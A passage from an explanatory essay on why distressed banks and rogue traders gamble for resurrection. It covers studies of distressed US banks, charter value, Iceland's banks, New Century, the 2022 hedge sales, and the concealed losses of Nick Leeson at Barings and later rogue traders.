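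Findings on other institutions are mixed. Ben-David and colleagues cite Rhys Bidder, John Krainer and Adam Shapiro, who found that banks with heavy losses from the 2014 fall in oil prices reduced their debts. They also cite Divya Kirti, who found that insurers hurt by the financial crisis took less risk. But Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen concluded that American banks whose share prices had slumped tended to buy riskier assets, although their study did not directly compare distressed banks with others.

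### Banks that the averages miss

The study covers commercial banks but not savings and loans, where the evidence of gambling is strongest. Most of the banks classed as distressed were also solvent, at least according to their accounts. Solvency only partly explains their caution, because the temptation to gamble starts before insolvency. But owners with a stake of 4 or 5 per cent of assets gain only from very large bets, which ordinary lenders can rarely find.

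Banks that closed during the year also dropped out of the data, and these were the most likely to have gambled and lost. To check this, Ben-David and colleagues measured changes over one quarter instead of four, which gives fewer banks time to fail, and found much the same pattern. They also found that distressed banks that later failed had, on average, cut their assets and staff too, and that their capital fell mainly because of losses. But in 1985–1994 these banks paid higher deposit rates than other distressed banks, so some may have been bidding for deposits to gamble with.

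A few reckless banks could also go unnoticed in an average. If 97 distressed banks out of 100 cut their lending by 12 per cent and the other three double theirs, lending still falls by almost 9 per cent on average. Those three could cost the insurer more than all the others combined. In the thrift crisis, a few dozen thrifts accounted for much of the cost.

The evidence that distressed banks became safer is weaker than the evidence that they shrank. Their Z-scores more than doubled within a year, but part of that rise happens automatically when a large loss drops out of the calculation. Suppose a bank has capital of 6 per cent of assets, earns 0.2 per cent in each of three quarters and loses 1.8 per cent in the fourth. Its Z-score is 5.7. If it earns 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent over the next four quarters and its capital ratio stays the same, its score rises to 76, even if the bank holds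 the same loans.

Regulators also calculate risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. In the later period, this total fell at distressed banks by about 7 per cent of their initial assets. But it falls at any bank that shrinks, even if the remaining loans are as risky as before.

In 2019, Ben-David and colleagues wrote that none of their results was consistent with gambling for resurrection. By 2020 they claimed only that the incentive to gamble did not dominate the behaviour of the average distressed bank, and they thought some distressed banks had probably taken more risk. The data support this narrower claim well.

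### Charter value

A bank's charter value is the future profit its owners would lose if the bank were closed. It comes from things like loyal depositors, knowledge of local borrowers and a lack of nearby competitors. It does not appear on the balance sheet, so owners can have much more to lose than their bank's net worth suggests.

The bank in the earlier example can take a bet that adds 50 to its net worth with probability 0.2 and otherwise subtracts 30. If its net worth is 10 and its charter is worthless, the bet raises the owners' expected receipts from 10 to 12. If the charter is instead worth C, the owners have 10 + C without the bet. With the bet, they have 60 + C with probability 0.2 and otherwise lose both the bank and the charter.

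| Charter value | Owners, no bet | Owners' average with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 13 |

A charter worth more than 2.5 stops the bet. In general, the owners of a solvent bank refuse this bet when net worth and charter value total more than 12.5, so a unit of charter value deters them as much as a unit of capital. Charter value is less useful to the insurer, because capital absorbs losses while a charter loses its value when the bank fails.

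Economists have long linked charter value to caution. Ben-David and colleagues cite Michael Keeley's 1990 study, among others, for the finding that banks with less valuable charters take more risk. They also describe a model by Javier Suarez in which a bank with little competition expects higher profits and so takes less risk. In a more recent model by Varraso (2025), partly insured banks choose how much interest-rate risk to take. Banks with little net worth take less, to protect their future profits, even though deposit insurance gives them a reason to take more.

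When the owners of an insolvent bank expect a supervisor to close it, however, a more valuable charter makes them keener to gamble. Suppose the bank's net worth is −10. The owners will lose the charter if they do nothing, but a bet gives them a chance of keeping it. Their expected payoff from the bet is 0.2 × (40 + C), where C is the value of the charter. This is 8 when the charter is worthless and 9 when it is worth 5.

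The owners might behave differently if they expect the supervisor to let the bank stay open and pay off its shortfall from future profits. Their stake is then C − 10, and they refuse the bet if the charter is worth more than 22.5. Few badly insolvent banks can have such a valuable charter, because the losses that made them insolvent usually reduce their expected earnings too. But a thrift that had lost money only because interest rates rose might still have a good local business. This could be one reason many insolvent thrifts in the Southeast waited for rates to fall instead of gambling.

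### Iceland's banks after August 2007

Iceland's three largest banks, Glitnir, Landsbanki and Kaupthing, collapsed within three days of one another in October 2008. By then the country's banking system had grown from being equal to national output in 1998 to nine times national output, according to *The Rise, the Fall, and the Resurrection of Iceland* (Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson, 2017).

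Baldursson and Portes (2013), in *Gambling for resurrection in Iceland*, argued that three Icelandic banks gambled during their last year. International lenders became reluctant to lend to them from August 2007, and by the end of that year the banks risked being unable to repay their foreign debts. They expanded anyway, when a cautious bank would have cut its lending and saved its foreign currency. They lent more to their own owners, who could no longer borrow abroad to pay for their other investments. They also found new depositors online, and from March 2008 Kaupthing's British subsidiary collected £2.8 billion this way.

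The banks also bought their own shares to stop the price from falling, then sold many of them privately to buyers who borrowed the money from the same banks. Suppose a bank reports capital of 10 but has lent 4 to a company that used the money to buy the bank's shares and owns nothing else. If the bank gets into trouble, its shares fall and the company cannot repay, so the bank has only 6 to absorb other losses.

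Neither Iceland's central bank nor its financial supervisor seems to have understood how much the banks were lending to their owners. By early 2007, firms connected to one businessman had borrowed the equivalent of half the three banks' combined regulatory capital. Most of what we know about this comes from a commission that parliament set up after the collapse and gave unlimited access to the banks' records.

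Outside experts had missed it too. In November 2007, Baldursson and Portes themselves called the international growth of Iceland's banks a "remarkable success story" in a report for which the Iceland Chamber of Commerce paid Portes. They later acknowledged that this was wrong in important respects, because the banks' published accounts had hidden so much.

The Icelandic banks' rapid expansion after they lost access to foreign credit is good evidence of gambling. Their loans to their owners are harder to interpret. The loans could have helped save the banks if the owners' investments had recovered, but the owners were also using the banks' money to rescue themselves. The Icelandic case was probably a mixture of gambling and looting, as Lincoln was.

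### New Century: gambling or fraud?

New Century Financial Corporation, one of the largest American subprime lenders, went bankrupt in early 2007. Subprime lenders make home loans to people with poor credit records or little proof of income. New Century took no insured deposits and sold most of its loans to investors.

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2010), in *Going for broke*, used records of individual loans made by the mortgage lender New Century Financial to argue that the company had gambled. In 2004 it suddenly began making large numbers of interest-only loans, on which borrowers pay only interest for the first few years. Many went to households with high incomes and good credit scores, but the loans were still riskier than standard mortgages, and their returns depended more on house prices. Landier and colleagues linked the change to the Federal Reserve's decision to raise interest rates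 that spring.

The type of loan matters because New Century already owned assets that would lose value if house prices fell. A cautious lender would have looked for new business that did well when those assets did badly. But a lender close to failure gets little from an investment that pays off only when its other assets have collapsed, because its creditors take the proceeds. It does better to bet again on rising house prices, because if they rise, all its assets do well and it survives.

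William Black, who had investigated failed thrifts as a regulator in the 1980s, rejected this account in a 2015 article. He argued that New Century was a fraud, citing the findings of a court-appointed bankruptcy examiner. The company's chief credit officer told the examiner that in 2004 it had "no standard for loan quality". In every month after March 2006, more than 10 per cent of new loans defaulted within the first few payments. The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought civil fraud charges against three former executives, who settled for about $1.5 million.

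Landier and colleagues had rejected looting as an explanation because the three founders had a lot to lose. In a passage that Black quotes, they noted that the founders' shares were worth $42 million in 2001 and $147 million in 2005, and that the founders had sold fewer shares than the company gave them. Black replied that the share price depended on fictitious profits, so it could not show that the founders were honest. He added that thrifts with a dominant owner had been more prone to looting.

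Black is right that careless lending on this scale is hard to explain as an honest gamble. A former employee said that New Century began to abandon sensible lending standards at the end of 2003, before the rise in interest rates that supposedly led it to gamble. But fraud does not explain why the company turned to interest-only loans for richer borrowers in 2004, or why its founders kept so many shares. Someone gambling with a failing company also has good reason to lie to the people who finance it. The case is therefore good evidence that a troubled lender may increase its bet on assets it already owns, but weak evidence that New Century's managers were honest gamblers.

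### Banks that sold their protection in 2022

Like the thrifts' old mortgages, a bond that pays a fixed rate loses value when interest rates rise. A bank can hedge this risk with an interest-rate swap, a contract under which it pays a fixed rate and receives one that follows the market. The swap gains value as the bond loses it.

A weak bank's owners may prefer not to hedge. Suppose the bank has a net worth of 2 and owns bonds that are equally likely to gain or lose 5 as interest rates change. With a full hedge, the owners keep 2. Without one, they get 7 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 3.5 on average. If rates rise, the bank's creditors or the deposit insurer lose 3. The owners would prefer the hedge if the bank's charter, which they lose if it fails, were worth more than 3.

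American banks faced this choice in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised rates quickly. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks*, calculated that swaps covered only 6 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2021. More than three-quarters of the banks that reported on swaps made no significant use of them.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had hedged about 12 per cent of its securities at the end of 2021 but only 0.4 per cent a year later. In that year, the duration of its assets rose from 3.7 to 5.6 years. Duration measures an asset's sensitivity to interest rates, so a further rise of 1 percentage point would have cost the bank about 5.6 per cent of the assets' value instead of 3.7 per cent. Some of the increase in duration may have happened without any decision by the bank, because homeowners repay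 old mortgages more slowly when rates rise, which lengthens the life of securities backed by those mortgages.

Other fragile banks made similar choices. Those that relied most on uninsured deposits, which depositors can withdraw quickly, were more likely to reduce their hedges during 2022. Jiang and colleagues called this "reminiscent of classic gambling for resurrection".

Managers might instead have sold the hedges simply to improve that year's accounts, without intending to bet on lower rates. The hedges had gained value as rates rose, so a bank that sold them could report a profit immediately. Selling them exposed the bank to higher rates whatever the motive. In an expanded study, *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024, revised 2025), Granja, Jiang and colleagues again compared Silicon Valley Bank's actions to gambling for resurrection, and described weaker banks' hedge sales as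 consistent with it. But they presented this explanation as speculation and removed the phrase from the title.

The newer study has stronger evidence that banks concealed their losses. A bank that intends to keep a bond until the borrower repays can classify it as "held to maturity". The bank then records the bond at cost and does not have to deduct any fall in market value from its capital. In 2021 and 2022, American banks moved almost $1 trillion of securities into this category, which kept an estimated $175 billion of losses off their balance sheets. Banks with little capital and many uninsured deposits were especially likely to do so. This let them put off raising capital or explaining their losses to supervisors, but it did not add to their risks.

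### When weak banks gamble

The simple model of gambling for resurrection assumes that a bank will certainly close if it does nothing, but real banks can sometimes recover by being cautious. In a 2017 study summarised by Ben-David and colleagues, Emilia Bonaccorsi di Patti and Anil Kashyap examined Italian banks whose profits had fallen sharply. About a third of the banks recovered, and these were the ones that had cut credit to their riskiest borrowers. Caution may not have caused their recovery, since a bank with enough capital to admit its losses can more easily stop lending to a failing customer. But a bank that can recover by lending less has little reason to gamble.

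The danger of gambling is greatest when the owners expect to lose the bank anyway. Thrifts with large shortfalls and little good business left were in this position, but most of the commercial banks that Ben-David and colleagues studied were not. The size of the loss therefore matters less than whether the owners can see a safe way to keep the bank.

Owners in this position also need money to bet with. Texas thrifts got it from insured depositors across the country, and Iceland's banks got it from savers abroad who could do little to check the banks' accounts. The average distressed commercial bank, by contrast, was losing deposits. A lender without insured deposits can also gamble if it can mislead the people who finance it. New Century raised money by selling its loans to investors who relied on its false claims about the loans' quality.

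Weak supervision makes it easier for banks to hide losses. Granja and colleagues found that in 2022, American banks supervised partly by state authorities were more likely to move securities into the held-to-maturity category than banks supervised only by national authorities. They considered this suggestive evidence that stricter supervisors enforce the accounting rules more consistently. In *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility* (2025), Matvos, Jiang and colleagues found that banks at greater risk of insolvency and under lenient state supervision had hidden losses on their loans. A bank that can hide its losses can stay open long enough to gamble, although many banks that hide losses just wait.

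Ownership has a less certain effect. Ben-David and colleagues cite a cross-country study by Luc Laeven and Ross Levine, who found that deposit insurance led to more risk-taking at banks with a large controlling shareholder. This fits the higher failure rate of thrifts with shareholders, and the loans that Iceland's banks made to their owners. But Ben-David and colleagues found little difference in risk-taking between distressed American banks with publicly traded parent companies and those that were privately owned. Owners' control probably matters most where supervisors are too weak to stop an owner who wants to gamble.

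## How did Nick Leeson's hidden losses grow until they broke Barings?

An employee can also gamble with a bank's money, and may start while the bank is healthy and its owners would be better off if he stopped. Nick Leeson did this at Barings, a London merchant bank founded in 1762. He was a rogue trader, an employee who takes unauthorised positions and hides them from his employer. Between July 1992 and February 1995 he lost about $1.4 billion, more than the bank's capital.

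### A job that should have carried little risk

Leeson joined Barings as a settlements clerk in 1989 and moved to its Singapore office in April 1992, according to Kong's *Collapse of Barings*. That July he began trading on SIMEX, the Singapore futures exchange. He also ran the settlements staff, who recorded the trades and handled the payments. Most banks separate these jobs so that one person checks the other's work. Brown and Steenbeek's *Doubling* (2001) explains that Barings thought the separation unnecessary because Leeson would only carry out orders from other companies in the group.

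Leeson mainly traded futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares. The buyer of such a contract gains when the index rises above an agreed level and loses when it falls below. The exchange makes both sides deposit cash, called margin, and demands more from whoever is losing in a margin call.

By 1993 Leeson was also trading with Barings' own money. Nikkei futures traded in both Singapore and Osaka, often at slightly different prices, and his job was to buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one. If the index then fell, he would lose on the contracts he had bought and gain about as much on those he had sold. This trading needed a lot of cash because each exchange required its own deposit, but it should have made small, safe profits.

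Leeson reported enormous profits. In 1994 the group that included his trading made five times what Barings had planned. One of his bosses called him a "turbo arbitrageur". The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry, notes that at one point his supposedly riskless trades brought in over 60 per cent of Barings' worldwide derivatives revenue.

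### Account 88888

On 3 July 1992, two days after the Singapore office started trading, Leeson opened an account numbered 88888. It was officially an error account, where traders put small mistakes until they can correct them, usually the same day. Within a week he had the office's software changed to leave the account out of its market reports. By the end of September, the account's losses had reached S$8.8 million.

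He had to hide these losses whenever someone was due to check the books. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a later High Court judgment, describes how he did it that September. He got London to send him a payment, which arrived on 1 October, and recorded it as received on 30 September, so the account showed a zero balance at the end of the month. From February 1993 he usually made a false entry at the end of the month and reversed it the next day.

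Leeson also owed his reputation to account 88888, which he used to create false profits in Barings' ordinary accounts. Shortly before the market closed, he would transfer trades from those accounts into 88888, and he later altered the prices in the ordinary accounts' favour. Suppose an ordinary account had bought a contract at 19,000 and the index had not moved. If he recorded the transfer at 19,050, the ordinary account showed a profit of 50 points and account 88888 showed a loss of 50. Barings had made no money overall, but its managers in London saw only the ordinary account's profit.

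Leeson was about £6 million down in the spring of 1993, and in his memoir, which Brown and Steenbeek quote, he recalled trading "harder and harder" to win the money back. He wrote that a rise in the market in July returned him to profit. The following Monday he used account 88888 again, and he later called it an addiction. Maitland Chambers describes the account as "consistently loss-making", which is hard to reconcile with his story, although Brown and Steenbeek also write that he always recovered his losses until October 1993. If he did break even that summer, he could have closed the account undetected. But he would have had to give up the profits it supplied to the other accounts, and with them his standing as a star trader.

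### Why doubling looks like skill

Leeson wrote that he had been sure his "doubling up" would pay off. A doubling strategy increases the bet after each loss so that one win recovers all earlier losses. Suppose a gambler bets 1 unit on a fair coin, doubles the bet after each loss, and stops at the first win. If he first wins on the fourth bet, he has lost 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and wins 8, so he ends up 1 ahead. The same is true whenever the first win comes, provided he still has enough money to place the bet.

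With 1,023 units he can afford ten bets, because 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023.

| Losses in a row | Chance of reaching this point | Total lost | Next bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 63 | 64 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 255 | 256 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 511 | 512 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,023 | No money left |

He wins 1 unit with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses all 1,023 with probability 1/1,024. His expected gain is

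(1,023/1,024) × 1 − (1/1,024) × 1,023 = 0.

Doubling replaces an even chance of winning or losing with a long run of small wins and a rare disastrous loss, without improving the odds.

Suppose he plays one such sequence every trading day, or about 250 a year, and hands over each win, so that he always starts with 1,023 units. He has a 78 per cent chance of getting through a year without a losing day. The chance of surviving n sequences is (1,023/1,024)ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 710 sequences, or nearly three years. Until he loses a sequence, an employer who looks only at the daily results sees the same profit every day and has good reason to trust him with more money. Brown and Steenbeek warn that such a trader may become too important to stop.

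Leeson's bets differed from bets on the coin. Trading costs made them slightly worse than fair, and a falling index can keep falling for months. He also had no fixed sum to bet, so he could continue for as long as he could get London to send more cash.

### The money from London

By the end of 1993 the hidden loss had passed 4 billion yen, or about $36 million. Leeson put it at £23 million in an extract from his book, published in The Independent as *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*, and thought Barings had credited him with a profit of more than £10 million.

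His biggest problem was now cash, because SIMEX required margin on the positions in account 88888 whether or not London knew about them. For a while he used surplus margin that customers had paid in. From early 1994 he asked London for dollars without saying which clients they were for. He claimed that SIMEX was demanding margin in advance, during the trading day, and that clients in other time zones could not pay quickly enough.

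He also recorded false trades, which reduced the margin that the exchange demanded. In an example that Brown and Steenbeek take from the official Singapore report, a client has sold 30,000 contracts and account 88888 has bought 27,000, so SIMEX requires margin on 57,000. At the end of the day, Leeson's staff record a false sale of 26,000 contracts from account 88888. The account now seems to hold only 1,000, and SIMEX requires margin on a total of 5,000. The staff reverse the entry the next morning.

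From January 1994 Leeson also raised money by selling large numbers of straddles. A straddle combines a call and a put with the same exercise price. The seller profits from what the buyers paid if the index stays near that price, but loses heavily if it moves far in either direction. For example, a trader might sell both options with an exercise price of 19,000 for a total of 1,000 points. He makes a profit if the index ends between 18,000 and 20,000, but at 16,000 he owes 3,000 on the put and loses 2,000 overall. Leeson received the buyers' payments immediately and could use them to cancel part of the deficit in account 88888. Like doubling, the strategy earned a steady income at the risk of an occasional very large loss.

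Barings' managers in London seldom questioned any of this. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that Barings had apparently lent clients more than £300 million for trading, although those clients had put up only about £31 million (Hansard, 1995). The bank's credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. An internal audit in the summer of 1994 recommended that Leeson stop running settlements, but Barings did not act on it.

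### January and February 1995

The hidden loss grew roughly ninefold in 1994, and then about fourfold in the first eight weeks of 1995.

| Date | Hidden loss |
|---|---|
| Mid-1993 | £6 million, which Leeson said he recovered in July |
| End of 1993 | £23 million |
| End of 1994 | Over £200 million |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million |
| After Barings' positions were closed | £927 million |

On 17 January an earthquake struck Kobe, Japan. The Nikkei dropped 1,000 points on 23 January, and Leeson lost money on both the futures he had bought and the straddles he had sold. He responded by buying more futures. He eventually held 49 per cent of outstanding Nikkei contracts for March on SIMEX and 24 per cent of those for June. He had also sold more than 28,000 futures on Japanese government bonds, a bet that bond prices would fall.

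In early February the markets moved in Leeson's favour for a few days, and he briefly won back everything he had lost since New Year. He still had about £200 million of losses from earlier years, and he kept betting. Over the next two weeks every market he was betting on moved against him. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Barings suffered a quarter of its gross losses on a single day.

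Leeson's losses grew so large mainly because he held far more contracts at the end. The Nikkei itself fell little further, from 17,785 on 23 January to 17,580 on 23 February, the day he fled Singapore, according to Kong. The index had moved up and down in between, and he also lost money on bonds and options. Barings went into administration on 26 February. ING, a Dutch financial group, bought it for £1 and took on its debts.

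Singapore's finance ministry appointed two accountants, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, to investigate. According to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*, they concluded that Barings could probably have averted the collapse until February, because the losses at the end of January were only a quarter of their final size. A quarter of £827 million is about £207 million, less than Barings' recorded capital of around £350 million, so the bank would have been badly weakened but could have paid its debts. Similarly, in the table of coin bets, stopping the gambler after eight losses, with two bets to go, leaves a loss of 255 instead of 1,023.

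### Did Leeson really double his bets?

Brown and Steenbeek looked for evidence of doubling in the daily trading of Nikkei futures on SIMEX. Leeson lost money when Japanese shares fell relative to government bonds. If he doubled, more contracts should have traded the day after such a fall, with no similar increase after a rise.

Between November 1994 and the collapse, a relative fall of 1 per cent was followed by about 4,400 extra contracts the next day, on a base of nearly 26,000. This effect was statistically significant, but the effect of a rise was not, and the difference between the two was significant (p = 0.010). Brown and Steenbeek found no significant pattern in the four months before November, and a weaker one after Leeson had gone. They concluded that someone, probably Leeson, had followed a doubling strategy.

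The paper's figures support this conclusion less firmly than it suggests. Trading also increased after rises, by about 3,200 contracts for each 1 per cent, although this response varied too much to be statistically significant. Investors often trade more after any large move, and this alone could produce the significant difference, because trading would then increase with both falls and rises. If Leeson was doubling, trading should have increased more after falls than after rises. It did, by about 1,200 contracts, but the margin of error is several times that. Trading had also increased after falls from July to October, by about 4,000 contracts for each 1 per cent, which is almost as much as in the critical months. In those critical months, the size of a fall explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in the next day's trading.

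The same test found no sign of doubling in bond futures, even though Leeson's behaviour should have been easy to see there. By November 1994, account 88888 made up 24 per cent of SIMEX's trading in those contracts.

Leeson also claimed that he was buying to push the market up, which was tested by comparing the prices of Nikkei futures in Singapore and Osaka. In the weeks between the earthquake and his departure, they cost on average 0.7 index points more in Singapore, a tiny difference on an index near 18,000, and most of it remained after he left. He may still have raised prices in both cities, since other traders would quickly have bought in Osaka if Singapore became more expensive.

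The best evidence of doubling comes from the official record of Leeson's positions in his final month. He bought more as his losses mounted and made only a few modest sales, all when he was ahead. The relationship between his losses and his positions is significant at the 1 per cent level. However, the record covers only about twenty trading days, and part of the relationship is automatic, because someone who holds more contracts in a falling market loses more money. But this effect can't easily explain the timing of his sales, which also matches his own account of 1993. We can be fairly confident that he raised his bets as he lost, but there is no good evidence that he followed an exact doubling rule or that anyone could have detected him from the exchange's daily figures.

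### Why another loss cost him so little

Once Leeson had hidden a loss, he would lose his job, his reputation and probably his freedom if anyone discovered it. Most of that penalty did not depend on the amount, because his career would have ended whether he had hidden £23 million or £827 million, though a court might have been more lenient over the smaller sum. A Singapore court eventually sentenced him to six and a half years on two charges of fraud and forgery, and he served about three and a half.

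Suppose discovery now would cost him F. If he keeps betting and recovers the loss, with probability p, he keeps his job and gains a bonus B. If he fails, the penalty is F + e, where e is the extra punishment for the larger loss. He does better by continuing whenever

p > e / (B + F + e).

If F is 100, B is 10 and e is 5, he should continue if his chance of recovery is above 5/115, or about 4 per cent. If the extra loss adds nothing to his punishment, any chance of recovery is enough. If the punishment doubled when the loss doubled, e would be 100 and he would need a chance of about 48 per cent. Kane's supervisor, who hides a bank's losses until he can move to another job, faces much the same choice.

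Leeson's bonus made the bet even more attractive. Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson* reports that he received £115,000 for 1993 and was due £450,000 for 1994. A doubling strategy with a fair coin earns nothing on average for whoever supplies the 1,023 units, but it can earn a lot for an employee who takes a tenth of every win and risks only his job.

Barings' owners had much less reason to want these bets. At the end of 1993, a fair bet would have either recovered the £23 million loss or doubled it. With capital of £350 million, the bank would have borne the whole loss itself, so limited liability would have given its owners no advantage. By the end of 1994, the hidden loss of £200 million had reduced the owners' true stake from £350 million to about £150 million. A fair bet to recover or double that loss would have left them with either £350 million or nothing, an average of £175 million.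 They would have gained £25 million on average at the expense of Barings' creditors.

Even then, the bet made sense for the owners only if Barings' charter value, its expected future profits, was below £50 million. It was probably far higher, because ING put in £540 million to pay Barings' creditors. The Independent also puts the bank's capital higher, at £560 million, in which case the owners would have had nothing to gain from the bet. But Leeson had a reason to gamble from the day he hid his first serious loss.

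Leeson may not have calculated any of this. Prospect theory predicts that people who cannot accept a loss will also take long shots to recover it, and his account of his panic and relief in 1993 fits that explanation equally well.

### Did Barings' managers know?

Edward Kane and his co-author DeTrask suggested in 1999 that Barings' managers may have known about Leeson's positions and let him increase his bets because they saw no other way to avoid disaster. If so, the whole bank was gambling for resurrection.

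Managers had warnings. According to The Independent, SIMEX wrote on 11 January 1995 to complain about a $100 million margin shortfall, in a letter that gave the account's number, 88888. Later that month the auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, queried a missing payment of about £50 million, which Leeson explained with a forged document. The inspectors, Lim and Tan, accused Peter Norris, the chief executive, and James Bax, the senior manager in Singapore, of playing down the missing payment and discouraging an independent investigation. Norris and Bax denied it, but the inspectors did not believe them. The inspectors wrote that managers could have remained ignorant of the account only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth". Leeson's colleagues found the account within hours of his disappearance.

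However, hiding an embarrassing discrepancy is different from approving a bet on the Nikkei. The inspectors suggested that Norris didn't want a larger failure to come out after his predecessor had left with losses of £11 million. That could explain a cover-up by someone who didn't know how large Leeson's positions were. The inspectors also found that a committee in London had told Leeson to reduce his positions, though it did nothing to make sure he obeyed. Managers relying on those bets to save the bank would have had little reason to send that instruction.

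Later proceedings did not establish that managers had taken part in the fraud. Singapore dropped its investigation of four men in 1996, including two of Leeson's supervisors, because it lacked grounds for criminal charges. A court disqualified Norris from serving as a company director for four years because he had failed to give Leeson's trading the attention his position required, but the judge stressed that the case involved no accusation of dishonesty (O'Hanlon, 1998, *Law Report*). The High Court found in 2003 that managers should have detected the fraud by the end of April 1994. The British inquiry also blamed poor controls, but it could not obtain all the documents from Singapore or determine whether Leeson had acted alone.

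So the evidence of neglect is strong, the alleged cover-up remains disputed, and Kane and DeTrask's suggestion is unproven. Managers also had a financial reason not to look closely. Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after setting aside another £102 million for bonuses. Leeson's hidden loss that year was £185 million, so the true profit before bonuses was about £19 million.

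## What do other rogue traders show, and what would have stopped them?

Between 1995 and 2011, at least four banks besides Barings discovered that one employee had hidden losses of more than $600 million. In the table below, the Daiwa entries come from the trader's confession and the American prosecutions that followed. Most of the others come from three investigations. The law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and the consultancy Promontory Financial Group wrote the *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002) for Allfirst and its Irish owner. *Mission Green* (2008) was an internal inquiry at Société Générale. In its *Final Notice* (2012), the FSA, Britain's financial regulator, explained why it was fining UBS.

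| Trader and bank | First hidden loss | Time hidden | Final loss | How he hid it | How the bank found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshihide Iguchi, Daiwa | Small, in about 1984; accounts of the amount differ | 11 years | $1.1 billion | Sold bonds the bank was looking after and forged statements | He confessed by letter |
| John Rusnak, Allfirst | Bets on the yen in about 1997; AIB later put that year's loss at about $29 million | About 5 years | $691 million | False options | Staff telephoned the banks he claimed to have traded with |
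| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale | None identified; first hidden position of about €10 million in July 2005 | 2½ years | €4.9 billion | False trades that he cancelled before anyone confirmed them | A capital calculation showed a huge exposure, and staff contacted the supposed counterparty |
| Kweku Adoboli, UBS | The FSA gives no figure; he was hiding trades by December 2008 | Nearly 3 years | $2.3 billion | False internal trades and late records of real ones | He confessed by email after an accountant questioned him |

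Iguchi traded US government bonds in New York and also ran the department that looked after bonds for Daiwa and its customers. When he lost money, he sold some of those bonds, then forged statements from the bank that held them so that the bonds appeared to be still there.

Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, a bank in Baltimore, bought yen for future delivery and lost heavily when the yen fell. To hide a loss of $10 million, for example, he would invent two trades with a bank in Tokyo, selling it one option for $10 million and buying another from it for the same price. The payments cancelled out, so no cash had to move. The option he sold expired that day, but the one he bought lasted about a month. By the next morning, Allfirst's books showed a $10 million asset with no matching liability. He replaced the false asset with a new one whenever it was about to expire.

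These trades made no commercial sense. A month-long option should cost more than one that expires the same day, and nobody who had paid $10 million for a valuable option would let it lapse. Allfirst produced no report of expired one-day options, so nobody noticed.

Rusnak's losses grew much as Leeson's had, from $90 million at the end of 1999 to $301 million a year later and $674 million at the end of 2001. His bonuses for 1998 to 2000 came to only about $329,000. Iguchi also seems to have spent years trying to win back a loss that began small. Adoboli's early trades are harder to classify, because the FSA does not say whether he first hid a loss or a position that was too large.

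### Kerviel's hidden profit

Kerviel fits the pattern least well. On 31 December 2007 he was hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion, and within three weeks he had made the largest bet of his career.

The evidence for this profit is strong. Société Générale calculated it from Kerviel's trades as €1,487 million, after matching his futures positions to the records of the outside firms that held them. On the same day, his trading assistant had sent him an email with the subject "Valo JK + EUR 1,464,129,513". An adviser to Kerviel's lawyer also confirmed the profit in an interview reported by Reuters (2008).

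The adviser added that Kerviel had been €2.2 billion down in June 2007. The adviser had an interest in showing that the bank must have known, so the figure needs checking, but it is plausible. At the end of June, Kerviel was betting €28 billion that share indexes would fall, so a rise of about 8 per cent in the indexes would have cost him about €2.2 billion. His main portfolio also needed an average of about €1 billion in cash from early June to late July, although that includes other payments.

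If the adviser was right, Kerviel behaved like Leeson in the first half of 2007. He increased his bet from €5.6 billion at the end of March to over €30 billion on 19 July, presumably while he was losing. By late July he was entering false provisions to hide gains, and in August he closed the position. But he then built another bet of €30 billion in September and October. By the end of the year he had closed all his index positions, so he had no loss to recover or open bet to defend. Yet between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bet €49 billion that shares would rise.

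A wish to recover losses cannot explain this bet. Kerviel may have made it partly because he could not report his full profit. He had declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, already six times the previous year's figure, and his desk's limit for market risk was €125 million. If he had announced €1.5 billion more, his managers would have asked how he had made it. As with a hidden loss, the bank's books didn't match its real position, and he would lose his job if anyone found out.

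But he could pass a little of the profit into his official results. In one portfolio he used €39 million of it to cover a loss of €36 million on shares and report a small gain. The bank calculated that legitimate trading could explain only about €3 million of the €25 million he claimed to have made on the bank's own account. According to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*, his bonus for 2006 was €60,000, and he asked for €600,000 for 2007 and received half. So ambition explains the bets he made after August better than desperation does, though neither explains why he needed one as large as €49 billion.

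The bank discovered the January position on 20 January and sold it over the next three days as markets fell, losing €6.4 billion. The hidden profit reduced the loss to a net €4.9 billion.

### Do other traders take more risk after losing?

Rogue traders are too few and too unusual to show how people normally respond to a loss. Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway's *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (2005) studied 426 traders who dealt in Treasury bond futures for their own accounts on the Chicago Board of Trade in 1998. Traders who lost money in the morning were about 16 per cent more likely to take above-average risk in the afternoon than those who made money. For example, if 50 in 100 did so after a profitable morning, about 58 in 100 would do so after a losing one.

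These traders risked their own money and had no employer to deceive, so neither limited liability nor fear of dismissal can explain the difference. Coval and Shumway thought the traders judged themselves by each day's result and hated to end a day with a loss. The losers also seem to have traded badly. They bought above the previous price and sold below it, and prices soon moved back.

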